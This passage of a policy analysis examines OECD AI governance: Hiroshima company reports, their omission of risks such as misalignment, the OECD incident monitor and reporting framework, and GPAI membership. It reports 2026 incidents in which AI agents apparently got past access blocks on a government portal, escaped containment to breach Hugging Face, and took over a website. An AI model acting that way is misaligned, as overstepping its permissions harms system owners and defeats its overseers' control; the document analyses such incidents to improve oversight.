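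A simple scoring system would probably have placed OpenAI well above Anthropic because OpenAI typed more of its answers into the form. Critics of ranking are right to object to that kind of score. But it would be reasonable to require companies to answer in the report itself, as Bogen and colleagues recommend, even if they have to copy text from their own websites.

### Risks that companies leave out

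A company can describe its procedures in detail and still say little about the dangers they are meant to address. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in a much wider group of companies. The researchers, at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, took the 100 largest listed companies in the world and a random 100 of the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, including annual reports, AI policies and any Hiroshima reports they could find. They then used a language model to search for acknowledgements of 24 AI risks, and human reviewers checked the results for each company.

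Of the 100 largest companies, 32% did not acknowledge any AI risk. The researchers estimate that the figure for the largest 1,000 is 62%. They also found no correlation between how severe 272 experts considered a risk and how many companies mentioned it. For example, none of the top 100 acknowledged the risk that competition would lead developers to release unsafe systems.

Thirteen of the top 100 develop general-purpose AI. Eleven of them (85%) acknowledged that AI can discriminate, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment, meaning that an AI system acts against the goals or values of the people it is supposed to serve. Misalignment is one of the main concerns about frontier AI.

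The 15% figure does not show how many frontier developers recognise the problem. The sample contains only listed companies, so it leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The 13 developers include Alphabet and Meta, but also AMD, Samsung and China Mobile, which few people would put at the frontier. With so few companies, one more acknowledgement would have raised the figure to 23%.

The choice of documents probably matters too, because Saeri and colleagues excluded model cards, which developers publish to describe individual models. They wanted to study how companies govern AI as a whole. But a developer that discusses misalignment is quite likely to do so in a model card, so the study is better evidence that listed companies rarely mention misalignment in their corporate documents than that their engineers ignore it.

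The researchers also found that 71 of the top 100 companies reported at least one measure against the risks but rarely connected it to a particular risk. They similarly object that version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire has no question about which risks organisations face or which measure addresses which risk. They acknowledge that some of its answer options name particular areas of risk, and that organisations may describe uses of their systems that would pose intolerable risk. But a company could still describe its risk management without naming any risk it has found. If it mentioned cyberattacks in one answer and human approval of an agent's actions in another, a reader would have to guess whether the approval was meant to prevent the attacks.

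Ségerie and Salter, of CeSIA, take a more favourable view in their June 2026 article, *Version 2 of the Hiroshima Process is good news for AI transparency*. Saeri and colleagues cite it for the main improvements, such as the structured questions and the coverage of agents, and agree that the new form is better than the old one. The two groups disagree mostly about how much better it needs to be. The complaint about missing risks seems right for frontier AI, because information about a company's procedures is useful mainly to someone who knows what the procedures are for.

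The OECD could fix this without new powers. It could ask each organisation to list its most serious risks, the main measure against each, and the evidence that the measure works. Companies already do something similar under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It requires a list of controls with a written reason for including or leaving out each one. A developer could still leave out an embarrassing risk, but the omission would be much easier to notice.

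### How the statements could become more credible

Better questions would make the answers easier to compare, but would not show whether they are true. Bogen and colleagues therefore want organisations to disclose whether an independent auditor has checked any part of their report, and if so, who did so, when, and what they found. Readers could then give audited claims more weight than unaudited ones.

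Ema and colleagues suggest that quality checks and external audits might work better outside the Hiroshima framework, so that reporting stays voluntary and companies don't come to fear it. An auditor could work separately, and the company could disclose the results in its Hiroshima report. OECD staff would then not have to judge any company's safety, which they currently cannot do. However, an auditor that a company selects and pays may be reluctant to criticise it, so it would be important for the report to name the auditor.

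Bogen and colleagues also want the OECD to ask more about how companies make decisions. They suggest that a good report would explain how independent the safety team is from commercial pressure, who has the authority to decide in high-risk situations, and what role the board plays. These may be some of the most valuable questions for frontier AI, because even the strictest threshold does little good if the head of product can overrule it.

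More practically, the study suggests that organisations state whom they are writing for and combine a readable summary with a technical annex. Ema and colleagues likewise propose that each report name its intended readers at the start. This would help people choose which reports to read, but it would not make a report for shareholders comparable with one for engineers.

All of this requires more work from companies that get little in return. When Bogen and colleagues did their study, fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the framework had submitted a report. The researchers suggest that governments and large customers could favour companies with good reports when they award contracts or funding. That would give companies a commercial reason to write more, but also a stronger reason to exaggerate, so independent checks would matter more.

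### Can voluntary reports lead to something stronger?

Business at OECD, which represents companies in the OECD's work, welcomed the framework in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025), the day before the OpenAI and Anthropic reports appeared. The statement praises the framework as a common format that companies use at their own discretion and that could make their measures against risk easier to compare. The first round of reports did not make comparison easier, partly because companies used the format at their own discretion.

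Supporters also hope that reporting will give companies a shared vocabulary. Ema and colleagues found that companies still used words such as "safety", "quality" and "transparency" in different senses, so the researchers plan a glossary. Without a shared vocabulary, auditors and regulators would have to work out what each company meant before they could check anything.

The more ambitious hope is that a voluntary framework will gradually become one that companies cannot ignore. The OECD's *From black box AI to operational AI transparency* gives the example of the bodies that coordinate the internet's names and technical standards, whose voluntary frameworks became reference points for everyone. The comparison is not very convincing, because a network that ignores the internet's protocols has trouble exchanging data with other networks, while a developer that writes a vague Hiroshima report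 can sell its model as before.

Climate reporting is a better precedent, and Saeri and colleagues describe how it developed. At first, companies reported their emissions and climate risks in inconsistent formats, and researchers collected what they could. In 2017, an international task force recommended a common way for companies to report, and regulators later built on its recommendations in mandatory standards. The Hiroshima framework could help AI regulators in a similar way by showing them which questions produce useful answers.

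However, the best evidence that climate reporting changed behaviour comes from after it became mandatory. Saeri and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Downar and others of a British rule that made listed companies publish their emissions. Those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. This supports requiring AI companies to report, but supports voluntary reporting only indirectly.

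Emissions are also much easier to report. A company can count tonnes of carbon dioxide, and an investor can compare the total with last year's. There is no agreed unit for the risk that a model will escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Regulators could require developers to publish test results instead, but they would first have to agree on the tests.

### What binding rules add

Laws already require some frontier developers to disclose information. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that build general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, as Saeri and colleagues note. California's 2025 law requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, and the law prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements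 about their compliance with it. New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

These laws have two advantages over the Hiroshima framework. A developer within their scope cannot decline to take part, as xAI and Meta have done with the OECD's questionnaire. It can also be fined for breaking the rules, whereas the OECD can at most remove a developer's name from a list.

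The voluntary reports have the advantage of being public. California keeps its incident reports confidential, and much of the technical documentation that the AI Act requires goes to regulators. Saeri and colleagues add that the Act does not require companies to report publicly on the AI risks they face or create. They accept that companies need a confidential channel for sensitive details, such as weaknesses in their defences, but argue that investors and researchers also need a public record. A Hiroshima report could provide part of that record, including for countries without such a law.

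Binding rules may already be making the voluntary reports more reliable. In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, Hersey (2025) points out that many companies in the first round emphasised that EU legislation influences how they govern AI. A company that gives the OECD the same account it has given a regulator has more to lose if that account is false, so that part of its report deserves somewhat more trust than a claim no authority has asked about.

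Even regulators depend heavily on what companies tell them, though, and employees are often the only other people who know whether it is accurate. The Future of Life Institute identified limited whistleblower protection as a gap in the EU's oversight of frontier AI and recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated channel for whistleblowers. The Hiroshima framework has no such channel either.

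## How the OECD defines and tracks AI incidents

Companies use their Hiroshima reports to describe how they try to prevent harm. The OECD relies mainly on the press to find out what goes wrong anyway. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news stories about AI and uses language models to pick out those that involve harm or a risk of it. The OECD has also published definitions and a standard form for reporting incidents directly.

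### What counts as an incident

The OECD's basic distinction is between AI incidents, in which harm has happened, and AI hazards, in which it plausibly could. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines both terms and adds three others for more serious cases.

| Term | What the OECD means by it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to an incident | An agent gets around the network limits of a test, and staff stop it before it reaches anyone else's computers |
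| Serious AI hazard | It could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster | A hospital discovers, before using a new AI system, that it recommends fatal doses |
| AI incident | It directly or indirectly leads to harm | Anthropic's Claude deletes a year of a law professor's lecture notes, which he later recovers |
| Serious AI incident | It leads to a death or to other serious harm | A self-driving car kills a pedestrian |
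| AI disaster | A serious incident disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope | A cyberattack by AI agents cuts off a region's water and power for weeks |

The deleted notes are a real case from the Monitor, and the other examples are invented.

An AI incident can harm people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda interpret this list broadly. A company's financial loss or damaged reputation counts as harm to property, and training a model on copyrighted work could be an incident before anyone uses the model. So both a fake photograph of an actor and an AI agent's attack on a company can be incidents.

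For frontier AI, hazards may be a more useful category than incidents because they include near misses. If a developer catches an agent escaping from a test, other developers need to know about it, even if nobody was hurt.

Perset and Aranda leave it to each jurisdiction to decide what makes an incident serious, but the OECD definition they provide closely follows the one in the EU's AI Act. Both require a disruption of critical infrastructure to be "serious and irreversible", so a week-long power cut that engineers fully repaired might not qualify on that ground, though it could still count as serious harm to property. The EU's definition is wider on rights, covering any infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, while the OECD's covers only serious violations.

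### The 2025 reporting framework

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) turned the definitions into a form with 29 criteria. They started with 88 criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal for product recalls, the Monitor, and the AI Incident Database, which a separate organisation runs. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that they considered necessary. GPAI discussed the report at its Plenary in November 2024, and members approved it by written procedure on 13 December.

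Only seven of the criteria are mandatory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system is related to it, for example as the direct cause
- information about the person submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity, from hazard to disaster
- the type of harm

The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the organisation behind it are optional. A report of a cyberattack by an AI agent could be valid without the date of the attack or the name of the organisation behind the agent. This lets members of the public report harm they have suffered even if they do not know which model a company used. But without a date or a name, it is hard to tell whether two reports describe the same event, or whether one model keeps failing in the same way. None of the 29 criteria covers when the developer discovered the incident or when it told the authorities.

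The form is meant particularly for governments and national authorities, but Perset and colleagues want anyone to be able to report. Submitters can identify themselves as regulators, users, people affected by the incident, or employees of the developer, among other roles. Some optional criteria suit frontier AI fairly well. They cover how much autonomy the system had, whether several AI systems interacted, and how to reproduce the incident.

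The framework does not oblige anyone to report, but countries can use the form for voluntary or compulsory reporting and make more of the criteria mandatory. The form is meant to complement their existing systems, and the OECD encouraged national authorities to test it.

### From news story to Monitor entry

The OECD also planned to let people submit reports to the Monitor through this form, but it was still developing that process in September 2025. At that time, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, entries came from the news in five steps:

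1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The Monitor takes only events tagged with an AI-related concept, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, filters out events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
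3. The models classify each article about an event separately, and the event takes the most common label. If two of three articles describe a hazard, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and adds details such as the country and type of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen according to how highly each outlet ranks in its own country.
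5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new entry.

The system runs every day on events from one to four days earlier. The published steps include no human editor, and the OECD warns that it does not independently verify the information. It also acknowledges that articles published after the four days are likely to become a separate event.

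Entries from late 2026 refer to additional categories such as "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use", so the OECD has probably changed the method since. All three models in the 2025 description came from OpenAI, whose agents caused some of the best-known incidents of 2026. There is no evidence that this has biased the results, but it is a good reason to have them checked independently.

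### What the counts measure

On 2 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* contained about 19,533 incidents and hazards, up from about 18,935 on 12 November, an increase of about 30 a day. The OECD's methodology page gives the daily average as 10 in one place and 30 in another, and the recent counts fit the higher figure.

Growth over a longer period is harder to measure because the OECD introduced its current method in November 2024 and then began relabelling older entries. It may have removed many of them, so totals from before and after the change are not really comparable. The Monitor had 12,883 entries, based on 70,612 articles, at the end of August 2024, according to *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence* (Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues, 2024), a Slovenian paper by some of the Monitor's builders. The total rose by an average of only eight a day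 over the next 27 months, so the recent rate would be a sharp acceleration if the totals were comparable.

Even with a consistent method, the count would partly depend on how much the press covers AI. Suppose one in every hundred AI events in the news involves harm. If the press doubled its coverage from 1,000 events a day to 2,000, the Monitor would add 20 entries a day instead of 10, even if AI had become no more dangerous.

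The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, while *AI incidents analysis and trends*, a 2026 conference talk by the Monitor's builders, reported that the share had remained stable as the number of incidents rose. A stable or falling share doesn't prove that AI is getting safer, because stories about product launches and stock prices also increase the total amount of AI news. Comparing incidents with how much people use AI, for example the number of agents in operation, would be more informative.

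The entries also differ greatly in importance. Of the first 17 listed for 1 December 2026, six were hazards. Five of these were warnings or forecasts, including one from Denmark's central bank and a prediction that advanced AI could wipe out up to $500 trillion in asset values. The sixth was about a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. None was a near miss at an AI developer, the kind of hazard other developers could learn most from.

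The data are better suited to showing which risks attract attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses them this way, dividing the stories into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracking each theme's share of the coverage.

### Errors and gaps

No published study seems to have tested how often the Monitor classifies events correctly or whether it works equally well in different languages. Neither the methodology page nor the Slovenian paper gives an error rate. Individual entries show what kinds of errors can occur, but they can't be used to estimate how common those errors are.

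Grobelnik and colleagues searched for incidents in Slovenia and found two. One was about the growth of Microsoft's carbon emissions. Its only apparent link to Slovenia was a remark in an article that the company used more electricity than the whole country. The researchers suggested that manual checks could be added later to verify incidents.

A more recent mistake appears in an OECD entry of 27 November 2026, which lists more than 1,000 data breaches in South Korea in "the first ten months of 2023". A story published in late November 2026 about the first ten months of a year was almost certainly about 2026, so the language model probably supplied the wrong year.

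The Monitor can also combine events that have little in common. One entry dated 1 December covers both a British test, in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network, and a real attack on Canadian government networks. The label "incident" is right for the Canadian attack, which also has its own entry, but the simulated break-in harmed nobody and would be a hazard at most.

Language bias is harder to spot from individual entries. The 17 entries for 1 December included stories from South Korea, Egypt, Denmark and Bangladesh, so the system picks up events outside the English-speaking world. Seven were about the United States, which could reflect where AI causes harm, which countries' newspapers write about it, or how well the software handles each language. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the Monitor with incidents that people collected independently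 in several languages.

### The AI Incident Database and the EU's reporting duty

The AI Incident Database also covers harms and near harms, but people review submissions before including them. Under the EU's approach, the information comes from the developer.

| | OECD Monitor | AI Incident Database | EU duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source | News articles | News reports that people submit | The developer |
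| Who decides what to include | Language models | Human reviewers | The developer, subject to the law |
| Threshold | Actual or plausible harm | Harm or near harm | Serious incident |
| Recipient | The public | The public | Regulators |

Human review limits the database's size. A recent entry is number 1707, which suggests it holds less than a tenth as many incidents as the Monitor. Like the Monitor, it depends on journalists. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the number of incidents in the database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had more incidents than all of 2024. Press coverage probably contributed to this increase too. The AI Incident Database has described journalism as a central but imperfect source and examined how bias may affect its records.

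The EU's duty can bring regulators information that no journalist has, but a developer can report only what it has noticed.

OpenAI submitted an incident report to EU regulators after its agents took control of a German website "earlier this year", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (7 September 2026). PYMNTS does not say when OpenAI discovered the takeover, so the case does not show whether the reporting duty got the information to regulators quickly.

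### Two tests from 2026

Two other incidents involving OpenAI's agents show how much a news-based monitor depends on disclosure. On 18 June, an agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated access blocks on Australia's Medicare statistics portal. According to the AI Incident Database, it opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, but officials were not aware of it accessing any personal Medicare information. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident.

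The breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, became public much sooner. An OpenAI agent attacked the platform from 11 to 13 July, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly attributed it to its own models on 21 July, according to the AI Incident Database.

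The Monitor needs one to four days to process a story. Unless someone had leaked the Medicare case earlier, these are the first dates on which it could have shown each incident:

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 June | 11–13 July |
| Disclosure | 10 September, to the government | 16 July, to the public |
| Earliest possible entry | 11–14 September, if the press had the story at once | 17–20 July |
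| Days since the event began | 85–88 | 6–9 |

The Monitor seems to have recorded the Hugging Face breach about as quickly as its design allows. The earliest entry that mentions it appears to be the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), dated 20 July. Its summary does not name OpenAI, which had not yet taken responsibility. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) does name OpenAI and has the date of the company's announcement. Entries seem to carry the date of the news, so both may have gone online a little after the dates they show.

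In the Medicare case, the OECD's Monitor has an entry dated 10 November on the Australian government's decision to create an AI regulator after the breach. There may well have been earlier entries in September or October. But faster software could not have produced one in June or July, when even OpenAI did not know what its agent had done.

The Monitor's later entries on the Hugging Face breach are less impressive than its first. By 6 September, at least 11 entries mentioned the breach. The OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates the attack to 22 July, more than a week after it happened. The OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) links it to a test of a new mode for OpenAI's coding agent, which the earlier summaries don't mention. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German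 Wiki* (2026) combines the breach and the German website incident in one entry.

Not all of the 11 entries are duplicates, since some contain new information or also cover other events. But a researcher who counted entries would greatly overstate the number of attacks on Hugging Face, and one who read only one entry could get the date wrong.

The AI Incident Database has one numbered incident for the breach. Its editors created the entry on 22 July, according to the Japanese version, *インシデント 1604* (2026), and have since added developments up to 25 September. The human editors were about two days slower than the Monitor but produced a much clearer record, which seems worth the delay for a frontier incident that officials may study for months.

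### What confidential reporting would require

Developers could tell governments about incidents in confidence, including those the press discovers later or never. In the Medicare case, this would have removed only part of the 84-day delay. OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to tell the Australian government, depending on when in August it discovered the access. A requirement to report within three days of discovery would have cut the delay by 7 to 37 days. The first 44 to 74 days passed before OpenAI noticed anything, and only better monitoring of its agents could have shortened that period.

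A deadline of this kind would have to be a legal duty under national or EU law, because the OECD cannot bind companies. The law would also have to define what companies must report. If an agent read non-public files but exposed no known personal data, its actions might not meet the EU's or the OECD's definition of a serious incident. For AI agents, a better trigger for reporting might be any unauthorised access to someone else's system, even if it did no serious damage.

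Near misses are harder to cover by law, because regulators may never find out that a company concealed one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries and discusses how voluntary channels can work alongside mandatory thresholds. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, favour combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. This makes sense for frontier AI, since a user or an outside researcher may notice a problem before the developer does.

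Companies will also want their secrets protected. A useful report might describe an unfixed weakness or explain how an agent escaped its controls. If it circulated among all 47 members of GPAI, one leak could help attackers, and some governments might use the details against their rivals. Access would have to be limited, probably to the developer's own government and those of the countries affected, with a less detailed version for everyone else. The law would also have to specify whether regulators could use a voluntary report to punish the company that filed it, because fear of punishment could discourage reporting.

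Somebody then has to read the report in time, even on a weekend, which is when the agent moved through Hugging Face's systems. A duty officer would need to understand the report well enough to judge its urgency and know whom to call in the affected country. The Monitor runs every day but has no equivalent role.

Finally, the recipient needs the power to follow up. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), investigators may need activity logs, documentation of and access to the AI system, and details of the tools the agent used. The paper also recommends what developers should retain and provide on request. Without the power to obtain this information, outsiders have to reconstruct events from whatever traces they can find, as researchers at Parse did for the Hugging Face breach. They published their reconstruction on 25 September, ten weeks after the disclosure.

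So far, the OECD has supplied only a common format. Its 2025 framework doesn't appear to include a confidential channel, a reporting deadline, an emergency contact or any power to demand evidence. It does require submitters to give information about themselves, such as their role and affiliation. Perset and colleagues note that policymakers may want further guidelines for obtaining information from people with "privileged access", but they don't propose a reporting system. In December 2026, the OECD still described the Monitor as an "automated media discourse monitor" and labelled it a beta version.

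Australia may provide some of the missing legal force at national level. The country's planned regulator will require rapid incident reporting and impose penalties, according to the Monitor's entry of 10 November. If more countries do the same, the OECD could collect the parts of their reports that are safe to share.

The OECD already does something similar with its Global Portal on Product Recalls, which contains recalls issued by government authorities in 47 jurisdictions. Recalls are public, so the portal doesn't show how to handle confidential information. But a database of incidents checked by national regulators would have fewer duplicates than the Monitor and could include cases that never reached the press. For this to work, the OECD would have to make the incident date and the name of the AI system mandatory, and add the date the developer learned of the incident.

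## Who belongs and who is left out

Any country can use the OECD's AI guidance and read its incident data, but only some have a say in what the OECD produces. Four groups of countries take part in different ways, and people often confuse them because they overlap so much.

| Group | Latest count | What belonging means |
|---|---|---|
| OECD members | 38 countries (November 2026) | A seat on the OECD Council, which adopts Recommendations and the budget |
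| GPAI members | 47 countries and the EU (November 2026) | A say over the partnership's programme, reports and new members |
| Adherents to the Recommendation on AI | 48 countries and the EU (June 2025) | A political commitment to the principles |
| Hiroshima Friends Group | 66 countries and regions (March 2026) | Support for the G7's Hiroshima process |

All 38 OECD members belong to GPAI and adhere to the Recommendation, so the first three groups differ only in which non-OECD countries they include. Romania, Peru and Ukraine adhere to the Recommendation but are not on the OECD's list of GPAI members. Romania is nonetheless close to joining the OECD, with 24 of the 25 formal opinions it needs, according to Antena 3's *România este foarte aproape de aderarea la OCDE, anunță premierul Luca Niculescu*. India, by contrast, is a full member of GPAI but was not among the adherents that OECD (2024)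 listed for December 2023.

The table's count of adherents comes from Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025), which reported that ten non-OECD countries had adhered. The Friends Group figure comes from CAIDP; Brookings counted 57 countries and one region in January 2026, perhaps from an older list. The Friends Group is the largest of the four, but joining it gives a government no vote in GPAI or the OECD.

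### GPAI's growth since the merger

GPAI had 44 member countries at the merger in July 2024. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026 and Egypt in November, bringing the total to 47, nine of them outside the OECD.

Before joining GPAI, Egypt adhered to the Recommendation in 2021, according to elbalad.news, and attended GPAI's Belgrade summit in December 2024, a ministerial meeting in Paris in February 2025 and the GPAI Council a year later. Saudi Arabia joined more quickly, about eight months after it adhered in June 2025. The difference may only reflect when each government applied.

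Croatia has also taken steps to join. Vlada Republike Hrvatske's *Prijedlog odluke o davanju suglasnosti za pristupanje Republike Hrvatske Globalnom partnerstvu* (2026), a draft government decision of 23 January, authorised the country's digital ministry to send the OECD a letter of intent and nominate experts, and said the fee would come from the state budget. The Croatian news site tportal reported that the government then gave its consent, but there is no sign that Croatia has been admitted. In February, ministers in the GPAI Council noted growing interest in joining, without naming any other candidates.

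tportal also describes joining GPAI as one of the conditions for entering the OECD. Romania's progress makes this doubtful, because it obtained nearly all its formal opinions while outside the partnership. The actual requirement may be adherence to the Recommendation.

### Entry conditions and the veto

A new member must adhere to the Recommendation on AI, pay €20,000 a year, and show that it plays a proactive role in advancing responsible AI, "grounded in human rights", at home and abroad. It must also be able to nominate experts who know enough about AI to contribute to the partnership's work. The OECD expects members to keep meeting these conditions, but its published rules include no procedure for removing a member that no longer does.

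A government that wants to join GPAI starts by emailing the secretariat. After a preliminary examination, the secretariat may invite it to complete an application form and to attend GPAI meetings while members consider its application. Members see the form as the applicant submitted it. If they agree by consensus, the country joins through an exchange of letters with the OECD. The rules set no deadline for a decision.

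Under the consensus rule, any of the 47 countries can keep an applicant out, as Science Business noted when the merger was announced. The published rules do not require a government to explain its objection, and they give the applicant no right of appeal. A country could meet every condition and still be rejected because of a border dispute with one member. Each new member can also block later applicants.

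Countries that were in GPAI before the merger had an easier route. According to GPAI's concept note, all of them had either adhered to the Recommendation or accepted principles copied from it word for word. India, Senegal and Serbia had not formally adhered by December 2023. Saudi Gazette reported ten adherents from outside the OECD by June 2025. Eight of these were already adherents in 2023 and Saudi Arabia was another, so at most one of the three countries can have adhered since.

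So at least two members had probably not taken a step that GPAI requires of every new member. The difference is mostly a formality, since ministers reaffirmed their commitment to the Recommendation in GPAI's New Delhi declaration, but it is awkward for a partnership that promises to treat its members equally.

### Saudi Arabia, Egypt and human rights

In its Belgrade declaration, GPAI (2024) named individual liberty, democracy, the rule of law and human rights among its members' shared values. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, has for years classed both Saudi Arabia and Egypt as "Not Free".

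Saudi Arabia pointed to its work on AI policy in support of its membership. The head of its AI authority said it had submitted more than 60 policies to the OECD's policy database, the third-highest total in the world, according to Saudi Gazette (2026). He also said membership would help extend the monitoring of AI risks to the Middle East. Egypt has a national AI strategy for 2025–2030 and ranked first in Africa in a 2025 index of government AI readiness, elbalad.news reports. In *Egypt Begins OECD Work on a National AI Strategy*, Whitehead (2026) noted with some surprise that Egypt, which already had a national strategy, began working on one with the OECD in September 2026.

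This record is reasonable evidence that both governments take an active part in AI policy. It is little help in judging whether their work is grounded in human rights, because a government can submit 60 policies to a database and also use AI to watch its critics.

Whether the two countries met the condition depends on how strictly members read it. If it concerns how a government treats its own people, admitting them is hard to defend. If it only requires AI policies that refer to human rights, both countries could meet it, but so could almost any other country. GPAI does not appear to have published an assessment of either application, so outsiders cannot tell which reading members used.

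The problem existed before these two countries joined. Türkiye, which Freedom House also rates "Not Free", entered the merged partnership automatically as an OECD member. Admitting more such governments may have benefits, since other members can now question them about principles they have formally accepted. But it weakens any claim that GPAI's members are all committed to democracy.

### How rich the members are

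The table below uses the World Bank's income groups of July 2025. The shares of population and output are rough calculations from 2024 figures, with output at market exchange rates.

| | OECD | GPAI, including Egypt |
|---|---|---|
| Member countries | 38 | 47 |
| High income | 35 | 38 |
| Upper-middle income | 3 | 6 |
| Lower-middle income | 0 | 3 |
| Low income | 0 | 0 |
| African countries | 0 | 2 |
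| Share of world population | about 17% | about 40% |
| Share of world output | about 60% | about 70% |

About four in five GPAI members are high-income countries. GPAI's members account for a much larger share of the world's population than the OECD's do, mainly because of India, without which the share would fall to a little over 22%. India is one of three lower-middle-income members. The other two, Egypt and Senegal, are the only members from Africa, which has 54 countries.

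The merger was supposed to change this. The GPAI declaration promised "a particular focus on low and middle-income countries", and OECD (2024) said the partnership aimed to welcome developing and emerging economies. An OECD official told Science Business that "Africa is a focus". Since then, GPAI has admitted two high-income countries and one lower-middle-income country, Egypt. Together the three have about 150 million people, or 2% of the world's population, and most of them live in Egypt.

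The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, and none belongs to GPAI. The €20,000 fee is probably not the main obstacle for most of them, since it is small even for a poor government. The requirement to supply qualified experts may be harder to meet. A country with few AI researchers and a small digital ministry has the most to learn from the partnership but is the least able to show that it can contribute. It would also have to spend money and staff time sending officials to two Plenaries a year.

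### Rules made by a few

Governments and scholars in the global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, have often objected that a small group writes the rules on AI and then offers them to everyone else. The UN's advisory body on AI gave this complaint some support in 2024. It looked at seven major initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and GPAI, and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none of them.

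The objection is partly about consent. OECD members wrote the Recommendation, and a country such as Kenya must now adhere to it as written to join GPAI. Yet Kenya's people use frontier models from other countries and may be harmed when fraudsters use them or when the models give bad medical advice in Swahili.

Kenya may not be able to ignore OECD texts, even though they are soft law. The EU put most of the OECD's definition of an AI system into its AI Act, which also applies to foreign companies that sell AI in the EU. A Kenyan start-up with European customers could therefore have to follow wording that its government had no part in negotiating. This part of the objection becomes stronger as the OECD gets better at turning its texts into law.

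Leaving countries out also affects whether the rules would work. China has some of the world's leading AI developers but no vote in GPAI or the OECD. An agreement on when a model is too dangerous to release could fail if developers in a major AI country had no reason to follow it. Admitting China would help solve this problem but would do little for developing countries such as Kenya. GPAI would be far more representative if it admitted 50 more of them, but that would not give Chinese developers a reason to follow its rules.

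Supporters of the OECD can reply that like-minded countries agree faster, as they did on the first AI standards. The OECD produced its AI recommendation in about eight months, while UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, took about two years to produce its Recommendation on the ethics of AI. But UNESCO's text covers more subjects, and all 193 UNESCO members, including China, adopted it in 2021.

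But the speed advantage belongs mainly to the OECD's own bodies. GPAI needs the consent of 47 countries, which have less in common than the OECD governments that agreed on the 2019 text. If a frontier standard were urgent, the OECD would probably do better to negotiate it among its own members, who would then have to defend excluding India and Brazil from the final decision.

Another reply is that membership has grown, from 14 countries when GPAI started in 2020 to 47 now. But the merger added 16 OECD countries, and growth since then has been slow. At the pace of the past 28 months, it would take almost 40 years for half of the UN's 193 members to belong.

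The nine members outside the OECD can use their vetoes to influence what GPAI produces. Egypt wants to use its membership to promote the priorities of African and other emerging economies, according to elbalad.news. That could improve the partnership's work, for example by adding tests in more African languages. But Egypt has no mandate from the 52 African countries outside GPAI, some of which may want different things.

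The OECD can also point to the G20's endorsement of its principles in June 2019, with the support of China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa. This is good evidence that governments well beyond the OECD found the principles acceptable, but much weaker evidence that those governments had shaped them, since OECD ministers had adopted the original text only a month earlier.

The G20 endorsed the principles before the OECD revised them in 2024, so the version China accepted lacks the clause on overriding or shutting down AI systems. The OECD could try to bring the revised text to the G20, but four G20 countries (China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa) still belong to neither the OECD nor GPAI. No low-income country is a G20 member, so even a second endorsement would not answer the complaint from the poorest states.

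The figures therefore support the objection more than the replies, though not equally for all of the OECD's work. Kenya can benefit from an incident database even if it did not help design it, but a standard for acceptable risk involves a judgement about dangers that people outside the group would also face. The OECD has included many more countries in its work on international tax, so it need not limit its AI negotiations to its present members. But adding members would not satisfy everyone, because a larger GPAI would lose more of the speed its supporters value.

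### What it would take to bring in China

China is a Key Partner of the OECD and endorsed the G20 principles. But it has not adhered to the Recommendation, does not belong to GPAI and does not appear to be in the Hiroshima Friends Group. Chinese companies cannot submit Hiroshima reports. When Science Business covered the merger in 2024, officials did not comment on whether China might join.

Full membership is only one of the ways in which China could take a larger part:

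| China's role | What it would require | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
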